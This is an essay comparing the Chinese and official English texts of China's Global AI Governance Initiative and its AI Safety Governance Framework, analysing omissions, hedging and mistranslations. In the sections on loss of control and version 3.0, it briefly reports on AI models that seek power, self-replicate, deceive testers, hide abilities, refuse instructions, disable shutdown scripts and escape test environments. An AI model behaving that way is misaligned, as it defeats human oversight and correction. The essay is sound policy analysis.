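The approved lists translate 大国 as "major country", as in Yunnan's "Major Country Diplomacy with Chinese Characteristics". The characters mean "big country", but the word is also the usual term for a great power. The *China Keywords* insider explains the choice while discussing a sentence that presents China as a responsible 大国. The insider thinks it best for China not to call itself a "big power" in external propaganda, and suggests "a responsible member of the international community". That phrase removes the claims to both power and size, while "major country" keeps the claim to size.

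The first official translation of 命运共同体 was "a community of common destiny". The *China Keywords* team objected that "destiny" sounded fatalistic, when the Chinese phrase was about countries taking account of each other's interests as they pursue their own. They preferred "a community with a shared future", which China's mission to the United Nations later adopted and asked the UN's interpreters to use. The Chinese phrase didn't change, so a reader who compares English texts from different years could mistake a translators' correction for a new policy. The English still varies somewhat, and the fourth volume of *The Governance of China* has "global community of shared future".

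### Fewer adverbs, softer verbs

Chinese official prose is full of words like 积极 ("actively") and 坚决 ("resolutely"), often used as much for rhythm as for meaning. English style guides for Chinese translators recommend cutting many of them, because an adverb attached to every verb soon stops adding emphasis. Joan Pinkham's *The Translator's Guide to Chinglish* (2000), a standard handbook, treats intensifiers as one of several kinds of unnecessary modifier.

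A sample text in *外交新闻汉英翻译*, a handbook on translating diplomatic news, follows this advice. It shortens the party's "strong leadership" (坚强领导) to "leadership" and omits "smoothly" (顺利) from the description of how a plan went through. Translators usually do this, but not always. In the sentence about China as a responsible 大国, the *China Keywords* insider drops 主动 ("on its own initiative") but keeps "actively".

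The same insider also recommends removing words that carry no information in English, such as 方向 ("direction") in a phrase about moving in the direction of balance, and merging points that the Chinese repeats, but says the first duty is to keep the information complete and accurate. Some of the recommended changes are hard to reconcile with that duty. In an entry on the united front, the party's network of allies outside its own ranks, 法宝 ("magic weapon") becomes "essential tool", and relations between social strata become relations among "people from all walks of life". The insider explains that strata exist in every society but are not something to publicize.

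Revision sometimes makes the English stronger. The insider's improved version changes China's aim from joining the "innovative countries" to becoming "one of the world's most innovative countries", because any country could call itself innovative and the Chinese phrase implies a top group.

Diplomatic warnings also tend to lose force. According to the Chinese readout of a phone call in January 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told US Secretary of State Marco Rubio 好自为之, which here means roughly that Rubio had better behave or face the consequences. The official English was "I hope you will act accordingly", and Rubio later denied receiving any warning. The obvious explanation is that the ministry softened the English. Bell suggests that in cases like this the Chinese version may be partly for show at home, so the English may sometimes be closer to what the diplomats conveyed. Comparing the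 two texts can't show which explanation is right.

### What the conventions predict

Under these conventions, the official English version of a Chinese AI document is likely to have fewer adverbs, less repetition and a gentler tone than the original, along with standard translations of common slogans. Readers can learn almost nothing about the document's policy from these differences. A missing "actively" would matter only if the Chinese had used the word to rank one commitment above another.

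Translators' conventions are a weak explanation when a duty, condition or accusation is missing from the English. The *China Keywords* rules require complete information, and Hu's translators regard omission as a serious fault, especially in a text on state policy. Someone may have made a mistake or revised one version after the other was finished, or a person with more authority than the translator may have wanted the change. Whatever the cause, official English versions do sometimes omit a political point, as when "public opinion struggle" disappeared from the English version of Xi's speech.

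A translator who has learned to merge repeated phrases might accidentally remove a duty, for example by taking "accept their legal jurisdiction" for a repetition of "strictly abide by their laws" and keeping only one. A softened accusation normally keeps some trace of the original, as "I hope you will act accordingly" does. If the English has no trace of the accusation, the editing went further than these conventions call for.

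## What does the English Global AI Governance Initiative change?

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. The announcement was a single sentence, under the fifth of eight steps that Xi promised in support of the programme. The Chinese version of the speech already used the name on the finished document, but the English version used "Global Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance".

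By early that afternoon, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published an English summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which used the name that became standard. According to Digital Watch's news report *China launches global AI governance initiative*, the Cyberspace Administration released the text. The ministry's English page is dated 20 October, and at least one later copy gives that as the date of issue.

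The launch-day summary lists five "core components" and leaves out the clause on supplying AI to other countries. It includes opposition to groups that "obstruct other countries from developing AI". The full English text uses the same words, and both leave out "maliciously", which appears in the full Chinese text. The ministry had therefore settled at least some of its English wording by the day of the launch.

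The full document makes eleven proposals. The first four and the last are largely about aims and how countries should treat one another. They cover what AI is for, selling it abroad, international law and military use, equal rights to the technology, and help for developing countries. The other six are about managing AI well: testing systems by level of risk, protecting personal data, avoiding bias, reviewing ethics, consulting widely, and using AI to control AI's risks.

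A line-by-line comparison of the Chinese and English files from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows five substantive differences, ten differences in degree and more than a dozen minor ones, if a change that recurs in the same form counts once. The six middle proposals contain only minor differences. The larger ones are in the opening paragraphs, the line that introduces the proposals, and the five proposals before and after the middle six. A different coder would probably move two or three items between categories, but changing that distribution would take many more moves.

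### Missing and changed points

| Proposal | Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 保障社会安全 | ensuring the safety of society | "ensuring social security" |
| 2 | 接受他国法律管辖 | accept other countries' legal jurisdiction | (nothing) |
| 2 | 利用人工智能技术优势 | using an advantage in AI technology | "using AI technologies" |
| 4 | 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development | "obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
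| 4 | 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" |

The missing jurisdiction phrase is the clearest case, and it could matter in practice. If a regulator in Kenya ordered a Chinese chatbot company to hand over records, the company could maintain that it obeys Kenyan law but dispute that the regulator has any authority over a firm with no office there. The regulator could cite the Chinese text to argue that this position contradicts China's stated policy. The English text gives much weaker support for that argument.

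The English version omits a concession. In the extra Chinese words, China accepts a fairly ordinary norm, that companies answer to the authorities where they do business. This differs from Mokry's sample, where the Chinese version usually showed more ambition at odds with existing norms.

The two cases of "maliciously" (恶意) are harder to assess, because dropping the word has two effects that pull apart. The English is milder, since it no longer accuses anyone of bad intent. It also covers more. Opposing *malicious* obstruction leaves a government room to argue that its own restrictions have a legitimate purpose, such as national security. The English opposes obstruction and disruption whatever the purpose, so a foreign official objecting to a Chinese export restriction would find the English more useful than the Chinese. It would be a mistake to lean on this too heavily, because 恶意 may be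 there more to condemn than to define. But the accusation is in one version and absent from the other, twice, and that makes both differences substantive. (The Framework has a related clause on the supply chain.)

The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits "malicious" only from the clauses about what countries do to each other. It uses the word in the third proposal, which refers to the "malicious use" of AI by terrorists and criminal groups.

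"Advantage" (优势) is the least certain of the five, because the Chinese phrase is ambiguous. It can mean one country's technological lead over others, or the strengths of AI as a technology. If it means a lead, the Chinese is directed at countries that have one and the English widens it to everyone, but the difference is minor if it means the technology's strengths. The first reading seems more likely, because the sentence is about interfering in other countries' affairs and the fourth proposal's complaint about technological monopolies is worded similarly.

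The rest of that sentence has a smaller ambiguity. In the Chinese, manipulating opinion and spreading disinformation could be the *means* of interfering in other countries and endangering their sovereignty. The English puts all of these in one list, which, read strictly, means opposing the manipulation of public opinion anywhere, including at home. The count excludes this difference because the Chinese punctuation permits both readings.

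"Social security" looks like an accidental mistranslation of 社会安全, the safety of society. The phrase states a precondition for developing AI, but a reader could easily take the English as a promise to protect the welfare system while AI displaces workers. The difference counts as substantive because "social security" usually means something else in English, but it isn't evidence of China's position on either welfare or safety.

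### Softer and firmer wording

| Place | Chinese | Close translation | Official English | English is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 难以预知 | hard to foresee | "unpredictable" | stronger |
| Opening | 我们重申 | we reaffirm | "We call on" | stronger |
| Lead-in | 我们倡议 | we propose | "we would like to suggest" | weaker |
| 3 | 应 | should | "must" | stronger |
| 3 | 遵守适用的国际法 | comply with applicable international law | "respect the relevant international laws" | weaker |
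| 4 | 都有……权利 | all have the right | "should have equal rights" | weaker |
| 4 | 鼓励 | encourage | "call for" | stronger |
| 4 | 阻断 | cut off | "disrupting" | weaker |
| 11 | 开展 | carry out | "Efforts should be made to conduct" | weaker |
| 11 | 积极支持 | actively support | "support" | weaker |

The English is weaker than the Chinese in six cases and stronger in four. With only ten cases, this slight difference could well be due to chance.

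The English version translates 我们倡议 as "We would like to suggest". The verb, 倡议, is the same word that the title translates as "Initiative", and "We propose" would fit it. "We would like to suggest" is how someone might raise an idea in a meeting, and it is an odd way to introduce a list that includes opposition to other countries' "unilateral coercive measures".

Where the Chinese text has "we reaffirm," the English has "we call on." The Chinese wording implies that China has taken this position before, and it introduces a statement of what countries should do. The English drops that implication and appeals to countries directly. The actions asked of countries are the same in both versions (sharing information, preventing risks together and agreeing on standards), so the difference is one of degree, though "stronger" describes it only roughly.

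In the third proposal, two changes partly cancel out. The Chinese reads "should comply with applicable international law", and the English amounts to "must respect the relevant international laws". "Must" is firmer than "should", but "respect" is looser than "comply with". The second difference isn't large, since respecting a law can mean obeying it. Still, the translators had better options. In the previous proposal, they translated the same verb, 遵守, as "abide by" and kept "respect" for sovereignty. *Contribution by China* (2025), a collection of Chinese AI documents published by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, includes a 2024 declaration in which the identical Chinese phrase about international law is translated as "observing applicable international law".

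The change in the wording on equal rights is easier to overlook and probably matters more. In the Chinese text, all countries *have* equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, but in the English they *should have* them. A country that blocks another's access to AI is violating the right if it already exists, but only failing to live up to an ideal if the right has yet to be established. At least one early reader took the second meaning from the English. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a news note by the privacy professionals' association IAPP that summarised a *South China Morning Post* report, said the framework "calls for" equal rights.

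The final proposal supports talks on a UN body to govern AI. The Chinese has "actively support" (积极支持), but the English has only "support". The omission is notable because the English keeps the adverb in the other three places where the Chinese uses it, including "actively support" for AI that helps with climate change and other global problems. A careful reader of the English might conclude that China is keener on AI for sustainable development than on a UN institution. The Chinese doesn't rank them, because it uses 积极支持 for both.

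Other details of the UN clause make the English firmer. The climate clause begins "We *should* actively support", a recommendation to everyone, while the UN clause begins "We support", which sounds like China's own settled position. The Chinese has neither "we" nor "should" in either clause. In the Chinese, China also supports discussing the establishment of a body (讨论成立), while in the English it supports "discussions ... to establish" one, which could suggest that the decision has already been made. Both English phrases can also be read in the milder sense, so the count includes only the missing "actively". Overall, it would be hard to argue that the English makes China sound less committed to a UN body.

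The same proposal calls for cooperation with developing countries and assistance to them. The Chinese has only "carry out", while the English has "efforts should be made to conduct", a stock phrase of translated Chinese. Neither version specifies who will make the efforts or pay for them. The Chinese verb has no subject, but the English adds "we" in almost every other such case.

The smallest of the ten changes is "unpredictable". The Chinese describes the risks as hard to foresee, which is slightly weaker, and the ministry's launch-day summary used the closer translation "hard-to-predict".

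### Who "we" are

The most common change in the document is grammatical. Chinese policy prose often omits the subject, and none of the eleven proposals in the original contains the word for "we". Only the first four contain a word for "should". The other seven are strings of bare verbs, such as "promote", "establish" and "uphold", that all depend on "we propose" at the top. The English version opens ten of the eleven proposals with "We should" and the remaining one with "We must".

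The added "we" is a minor difference, since English needs a subject and "we" is a natural choice, but it affects how the text reads. The Chinese places the duty to obey local law on whoever supplies AI to another country, while the English "we should respect" plainly includes China, so it sounds more like a promise about China's own conduct. In the next sentence, "We oppose" can only be China giving its opinion. Readers have to work out each time whether "we" means China or every country, and in a few places, such as building ethical review systems, it's not obvious which.

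Most of the other minor differences are routine. The English omits 不断 ("continually"), which appears three times in the Chinese. It translates "fate" (命运) as "future", in line with the standard translation of the slogan about humanity's shared future. It drops universities from a list of participants but keeps research institutes. It calls governing mechanisms "efficient" where the Chinese calls them "effective" (有效), a common slip. It also renders "open-source AI technology" as making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms", which is clearer than the original and perhaps a little more definite.

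### Human control

The English translates the fifth proposal's clause on human control, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, in full as "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Both versions place this duty on 研发主体 ("R&D entities"), the organisations that develop AI, and not directly on governments. The English adds "should" at the start of the sentence because the Chinese has a bare verb there, as it does elsewhere.

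The neighbouring safety measures are also the same in substance. Both versions call for testing based on risk levels, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Both also call for countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI. A researcher can rely on the English to find out whether China takes a position on AI escaping human control.

### A check against another translation

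The close translations in the tables involve some judgement, so it helps to compare them with someone else's, made for another purpose. A blog post on Chinese AI policy, *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), sets the full Chinese text beside what it calls a "crude" English translation. The English is literal enough to look like machine output.

This translation differs from the official English at 12 of the 15 places in the two tables. It uses "accept the jurisdiction", "maliciously" (both times), "abide by applicable international law", "actively support", "we reiterate" and "we propose", and it says countries "have the right" to AI. It matches the official English at the other three places, omitting "advantage", writing "social security" and calling the risks "unpredictable".

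That rate is somewhat lower than the one Mokry got from machine translation, especially for substantive differences, where this translation reveals three of the five. The two it misses are the ambiguous one and the probable accident, which is some reason to give them less weight as evidence of deliberate changes. There is also less reason to worry that a translation tool will repeat memorized official English and hide the differences, since this translation appeared about ten months after the official one and still has the jurisdiction phrase.

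### The copies

Other official copies repeat the English word for word. China's consulate in Sydney posted the Ministry of Foreign Affairs text on 25 October 2023. Two days later, a commerce ministry website posted the same wording, crediting the site of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Because these agencies all circulated the same English version, the omissions can't be an error in a single copy.

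The UN copy matters more. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun (2023), China's ambassador to the UN, sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it on 30 October with the same English text and the label "Original: English".

For the UN's purposes, then, the English is the original, and its gaps can spread into other languages. The United Nations' library record of the letter (2023) lists versions in all six official UN languages. The Arabic version, Zhang's *رسالة مؤرخة 23 تشرين الأول/أكتوبر 2023 موجهة إلى الأمين العام* (2023), is also labelled "Original: English". It omits the duty to accept jurisdiction, uses "respect" for international law where the Chinese calls for compliance, and translates "social security" literally. An Egyptian diplomat reading it has no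 reason to suspect that the Chinese differs, and checking it against the English would not reveal the difference.

The latest copy is in the UNCTAD file from November 2025. China submitted the Initiative there in both languages, so one document contains a Chinese text with the jurisdiction phrase and an English text without it. Nobody had revised the English in two years. It still has a typing error from the ministry's English file, a wide Chinese comma between "frameworks" and "norms", which the General Assembly's editors had corrected in 2023.

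### Readers who have only the English

Reference works and summaries repeat the English version. AGORA, a research database of AI laws and policies, reproduces most of the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and adds a short summary, but doesn't include the Chinese. It also labels the Initiative "enacted" and says it applies mainly to the private sector, which is a strange description of either the English or the Chinese version. The law firm Akin Gump's summary closely follows the ministry's launch-day remarks, in places word for word.

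How much the English misleads these readers depends on what they need. It is adequate for comparing national positions on testing, privacy, bias or human control. A lawyer advising a government that buys Chinese AI could not rely on it, because the English omits the document's most useful commitment. A diplomat judging how strongly China objects to chip export controls would find the objection and its reference to "unilateral coercive measures", but not the charge of malice. The diplomat would also conclude that China wants every country to have equal rights to AI, when the Chinese text treats those rights as already existing.

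## What does the English AI Safety Governance Framework change?

The Framework is longer and more technical than the Initiative, and its English version differs from the Chinese in other ways. Most of the differences affect how likely a danger sounds or how firm a duty is. Some make the wording stronger, and others make it weaker.

### A technical document, reissued every September

TC260 has released a version of the framework at each of the last three national cybersecurity weeks: 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, 2.0 in Kunming on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026. None is binding. The Cyberspace Administration announced version 2.0 as a TC260 "technical document", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

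The wording still matters to anyone trying to predict what China will regulate next. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 circulated a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. In a state television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, said that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

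TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. Version 2.0 adds a third group, derivative risks (衍生安全风险), meaning wider effects on society and the environment such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. It also grades risks on five levels from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds sections on robots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

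State media took time to settle on an English name for the framework. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), published the day TC260 released the framework, translated anquan as "security", although TC260's English title used "Safety". A year later, Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) translated the same word as "safety".

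*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives several passages of version 2.0 in both Chinese and English. Its English matches the phrases that Sheehan and Singer quote from the official version, so the glossary seems to use the official English rather than a new translation.

Comparing the English version of one edition with the Chinese version of another gives weaker evidence, because the drafters may have changed the Chinese in between. But they reuse a lot of material. The opening principles in the English version of 1.0 and the Chinese version of 3.0 match almost item by item, from "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" to the hope that AI will benefit humanity.

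### AI competing for control

The English text of version 1.0 bluntly describes the most extreme risk, stating that as the technology develops, "there is a risk" of AI gathering outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans".

The Chinese of version 2.0 has the same steps in the same order, but begins with 未来，不排除, "in the future, it cannot be ruled out that". Chinese officials use 不排除 for a possibility that they neither predict nor dismiss. The official English replaces it with "may", so that AI "may undergo sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a *China Daily* report, shows that the translators could have stayed closer to the Chinese, since it says "it cannot be excluded that AI may experience" such leaps.

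The difference in 2.0 is small, and many careful translators would accept "may" for 不排除 ("does not rule out"). "There is a risk" in version 1.0 is further from the Chinese, if the Chinese of 1.0 also had 不排除. It probably did, since the two sentences are otherwise so alike, but the drafters could have added the phrase in 2025 together with the "leaps", which are new in that edition. If 1.0 did have the phrase, its English asserts a risk that the Chinese merely does not rule out. That would be a mild exaggeration, because the Chinese sentence in 2.0 also ends with the word for risk (风险).

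There is a similar problem with the verb for what AI might do to people. The 2024 English uses "seize", which is more violent than "competing with humanity for control" in the English of 2.0. The later wording is a good translation of 争夺 (to contend for something), the verb in the Chinese of 2.0. If the Chinese verb was the same in both years, someone who read only the English could wrongly conclude that China had toned down its fears, when only the translation had improved.

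A less obvious change in 2.0 is that the English explains how the danger would arise. The Chinese is a string of verbs separated by commas: AI leaps ahead, acquires resources, replicates, becomes self-aware, seeks power. The English links these steps causally, with the leap "enabling" AI to acquire resources, replicate and become self-aware, and "this could drive AI to seek external power". Researchers disagree about what would lead an AI system to seek power, and many think it could do so without self-awareness, because power is useful for almost any goal. The English seems to treat power-seeking as a result of the earlier steps, which the Chinese does not clearly do, but this difference probably only came from breaking up a long sentence.

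The English also omits the Chinese text's quotation marks around "self-awareness" in the heading and "leap" in the text. Chinese writers use quotation marks for figurative or unfamiliar terms as well as to express scepticism, so the marks here are not necessarily sceptical.

Version 3.0 treats some of this as a current risk rather than a future one. Its Chinese text lists unexpected behaviour among the ordinary risks of current models. It says they may (可能) take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real systems. The text still says only that AI "may even" (甚至可能) escape human control altogether.

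### Weapons knowledge

Version 2.0's passage on weapons warns of a more immediate danger. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, which include basic theory about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, lets users get more information from the model. The Chinese text then states the consequences of failing to control this effectively.

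| Chinese, 2.0 | Close translation | Official English | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 不排除 (AI and control) | it cannot be ruled out | "may" | "it cannot be excluded" |
| 如不能有效管控 (weapons) | if not effectively controlled | "Without insufficient management" | "If not effectively governed" |
| 将被……利用 (weapons) | will be exploited by | "may be able to" | "could be exploited by" |

The Chinese uses 将 ("will"), while both English versions express only a possibility. In a sentence with "if", 将 can also mean "would", so the drafters were predicting what would follow from a lack of control, not that terrorists will build these weapons. "May be able to" is still clearly weaker, and it shifts the sentence from what terrorists would do with AI to what they might manage to do. This difference in degree is in the opposite direction from the one in the passage on AI and control.

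The two changes matter more together than separately. In Chinese, AI competing for control is a remote possibility, and terrorists exploiting uncontrolled AI is an expected consequence. In the official English, both are things that "may" happen. Sheehan and Singer ask how the party ranks the nearly thirty risks in the document. The contrast between 不排除 and 将 is one of the few clues in the text, and it disappears in English. (It's a clue about likelihood only. A remote risk can still worry people more than a likely one.)

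"Without insufficient management" is a mistake. Taken literally, it means terrorists may get the knowledge when management is *good enough*. Most readers will correct it without noticing, but a machine translation from the English into Arabic or French might reproduce the error.

In this passage, the English expresses doubt only about whether the terrorists would succeed. It is firm again in the next sentence, where their success "would render existing control systems ineffective".

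### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In English-language writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Chinese 失控 is an everyday word closer to "out of control", and can also describe a fire or a crowd. Version 2.0 uses it both for AI escaping human control and for weapons knowledge spreading to people who shouldn't have it. The English version translates 失控 in several ways, and also uses "loss of control" for a different Chinese phrase.

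| Chinese, 2.0 | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 防范失控 | guard against loss of control | "prevent loss of control" |
| 失控风险 | the risk of losing control | "uncontrolled risks" |
| 人工智能失控事件 | incidents of AI getting out of control | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 武器知识、能力失控 | weapons knowledge and capabilities getting out of control | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" |
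| 脱离人类控制 | escaping human control | "loss of human control" |

"Uncontrolled risks" is the worst of these. The principle in the Chinese text is to guard strictly against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. An uncontrolled risk could be any risk that nobody is managing, such as a disease or a debt, so the English loses the link to AI escaping human control, though the rest of the sentence, on keeping AI under human control, partly restores it. When a law professor, Hong Yanqing, restated this principle in a commentary, Jiang translated the phrase as "runaway risks", which is much better. "Incidents where AI loses control" oddly sounds as if the AI was in control to begin with.

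The two meanings of "loss of control" are easy to confuse in English. Jiang's section "Preventing loss of control" begins with keeping AI under human control, then gives "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons as an example of the same concern. Sheehan and Singer separate the two, discussing weapons misuse in one paragraph and loss of human control in the next.

The term 失控 isn't perfectly clear in Chinese either. Tsinghua CISS notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of it for AI, and proposes defining it as an AI system failing to pursue the goals people intended, or people being unable to effectively supervise and intervene in what it does. The weapons passage doesn't fit that definition, yet the glossary includes it in the same entry. But Chinese grammar makes clear in each case what is out of control, and the word doesn't suggest a rogue AI by default.

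Counting "loss of control" in the English text is therefore a misleading way to measure China's concern about rogue AI. In version 1.0, the phrase appears in a list of ordinary malfunctions in areas such as finance, energy and self-driving cars. The passage about AI taking control from people has the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", so the count could miss it.

The Chinese text of version 3.0 uses 失控 ("loss of control") even more broadly. The leading example in the principle on preventing loss of control is now agents' behaviour getting out of control (智能体行为失控), and a passage on groups of robots uses 失控 for a single machine going wrong. The word can therefore cover problems as different as a warehouse robot driving into a shelf and an AI system resisting shutdown. If a translator used "loss of control" for both, English readers would have to work out which one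 was meant.

### Firmer countermeasures

The English version of 2.0 sometimes states more strongly than the Chinese what people should do about these risks. The clearest example is testing for loss of control. In the Chinese text in Tsinghua CISS, "developers regularly carry out tests" (开发者定期进行测试) to judge whether a model could create such a risk. The English reads, "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing."

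The bare verb, as in the Initiative, expresses what the drafters want to happen, while "will be required" suggests that a rule is coming. By Mokry's categories this is a difference in degree, since both versions call for developers to test, but it is probably the most consequential difference in the passages on extreme risk. A foreign negotiator could easily quote the English as evidence that China plans to make loss-of-control testing compulsory, which the Chinese sentence doesn't support.

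This comparison calls for slight caution because the glossary's extracts weren't copied exactly. The English extract here refers to an appendix that the Chinese extract doesn't mention. If the Chinese extract is missing a word such as 应 ("should"), the gap between the two versions is smaller, but it remains.

The same passage has smaller changes in the same direction. "Strengthen management" (加强……管理) of what people use AI for becomes "tighten controls", and "relevant requirements" (相关要求) for AI in weapons-related settings become "clear requirements". The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) translates a very similar measure more literally. In a plain-text copy, the first part reads "bolster enduse management", which is clumsier but closer to the Chinese. An English reader who compared the two editions would see a tougher policy on end use in 2025, but some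 of that toughness comes from the translation.

### The supply chain

Both the Chinese and English versions of the Framework criticize countries for restricting AI technology. The English text of version 1.0 keeps the accusation of malice that the foreign ministry's translators dropped from the Initiative, but it states less definitely that anyone is imposing such restrictions. The matching passage in the Chinese text of version 3.0 states this without that qualification.

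| Chinese, 3.0 (2026) | Close translation | Official English, 1.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 个别国家利用 | a few countries use | "certain countries may use" |
| 技术垄断 | technological monopoly | "technology barriers" |
| 恶意阻断 | maliciously cut off | "maliciously disrupt" |
| 带来突出的……风险 | bring prominent risks | "can lead to significant risks" |

By September 2024, the United States had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China for almost two years, so "may" was a strange word to use because it made the restrictions sound hypothetical.

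Either the translators softened the sentence in 2024 or the drafters hardened it later. The paragraph changed somewhat between editions. The English version of 1.0 begins with a sentence about the industry's "highly globalized supply chain" that 3.0 lacks, and 3.0 adds services to the chips, software and tools that could be cut off. The Initiative doesn't show which happened, because it opposes cutting off the supply chain but doesn't directly state that anyone is doing so.

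The translators' habit of hedging seems a more likely explanation than diplomacy, because TC260's English adds this kind of doubt elsewhere. In 2.0, risks that "threaten" (威胁) humanity's survival become risks that "could threaten" it, a change that diplomacy can hardly explain. The English of 1.0 also uses "can" or "may" in most of its descriptions of risk, as is normal in an English risk catalogue. The "may" about export restrictions could easily come from the same habit, even though it weakens an accusation against foreign governments.

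Keeping "maliciously" lets China object to other countries' export controls and still defend having some. The English version of 1.0 also says that developers supplying AI models abroad "should comply with export control requirements", presumably China's own. If the document condemned every export restriction, it would contradict itself a few pages later.

It also shows that Chinese state translators have no general rule against applying the word to other governments.

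### Ideological security and cognitive warfare

TC260's translators also kept political terms that other official translators tend to avoid. In the English version of Framework 1.0, false or harmful AI content can threaten "ideological security" as well as national security. To a party official, the term means protecting the party's ideas from rival ones, but to many foreign readers it sounds like censorship. The official English version of Xi's 2021 speech, by contrast, avoided the related term "ideological work".

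"Cognitive warfare", a military term for attempts to influence what a population believes, is more striking. 1.0 uses it in the English heading "Risks of usage in launching cognitive warfare". The text under the heading lists fake news and terrorist content, then interference in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order, and harm to their sovereignty. That last group closely follows the second proposal of the Initiative, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 干涉他国内政、社会制度及社会秩序 and then harm to sovereignty. The Initiative, a diplomatic text, describes this conduct without calling it warfare, as the more technical 1.0 does.

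A softer English term, "cognitive confrontation", was available. Jiang quotes a Shanghai researcher, Wang Yingchun, describing cognitive confrontation as a familiar topic in AI safety. Wang may have used a different Chinese word, so the quote doesn't prove that *China Daily* toned anything down.

The literal wording suggests that TC260 either didn't consider how these terms would sound abroad or didn't mind. This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that the Framework is mainly for readers inside China.

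### New passages in version 3.0

The Chinese text of TC260's third edition goes further on extreme risk than the second edition did. Its preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then improves itself again. It states that AI has *already* shown (已显现出) this self-accelerating tendency, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed (会否超出) people's ability to foresee and control them.

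The sentence therefore presents the acceleration as a fact and the loss of control as an open question. The English version of 2.0 lost this kind of distinction when it used "may" for both 不排除 and 将. An English version that described AI as "showing signs" of self-improvement, or said that AI "may" improve itself, would be noticeably weaker than the Chinese.

The opening principles now include actively studying consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). The verb 研究, to study or look into, commits China to considering such norms, and perhaps to discussing them with others, but not to adopting any. Translating it as "develop" would be too strong. Omitting "actively" (积极) would matter much less.

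The mention of threats to human survival also moves, from the principle on preventing loss of control in 2.0 to the first principle in 3.0. There it comes last in a list of harms that call for timely measures, after harm to the public's rights, the public interest and national security. The loss-of-control principle keeps its heading, but its text now puts more weight on AI agents and misuse.

Comparing the English of 1.0 with the Chinese of 3.0 can easily make the drafters' revisions look like substantive differences between the languages. In the English of 1.0, the list in the first principle puts national security first and individuals' rights last, and doesn't mention human survival. The general principles in that edition also promise to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which the matching Chinese paragraph in 3.0 doesn't mention. The drafters almost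 certainly made these changes, because a translator is unlikely to have invented a promise about sovereignty.

The bilingual contents pages of 3.0 allow a rougher check for missing material. Every Chinese heading, including those for the three appendices, has an English counterpart, so the translators didn't leave out a whole section. The Chinese takes up 48 pages, and the English runs from page 49 to at least page 130. English usually takes more space than Chinese, and here it takes about 1.7 times as many pages. The ratio varies by section, but no section is shorter in English. The appendix on agents, for example, has about nine pages in Chinese and 14 in English. Page counts can't reveal omissions as short as the Initiative's, though, which were only a few characters long.

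### Signs of hurried translation

The English contents page of 3.0 contains several mistakes. It misspells "management" in "Strengthening measures for AI safety managment". It also translates the third group of risks, 衍生安全风险, as "Secondary safety risks" in the chapter on risks but "derivative safety risks" in the chapter on countermeasures. Unlike "derivative", "secondary" can suggest that a risk is less important, and this group includes AI escaping human control. A reader who searches for safeguards against "secondary" risks won't find a heading with that word.

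Some of the inconsistency comes from reusing old English. The first principle in 3.0, "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", repeats the 2024 heading word for word. All four principles were commands in 2024, but most of the others are now phrases such as "Promoting openness and cooperation", so the first no longer matches them. In both years, the contents page is titled "Content" instead of "Contents". Version 2.0 also mixes old and new wording. A countermeasure about training data repeats the 2024 phrase "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles", while the new passage on weapons knowledge has "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

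The earlier editions contain other translation errors. The most serious is "without insufficient management" in 2.0, which reverses the meaning. The English version of 1.0 has AI "become self-aware, seeking for external power" and recommends better technology to "prevent, detect, and navigate the cognitive warfare", where "navigate" probably translates a verb meaning "respond to".

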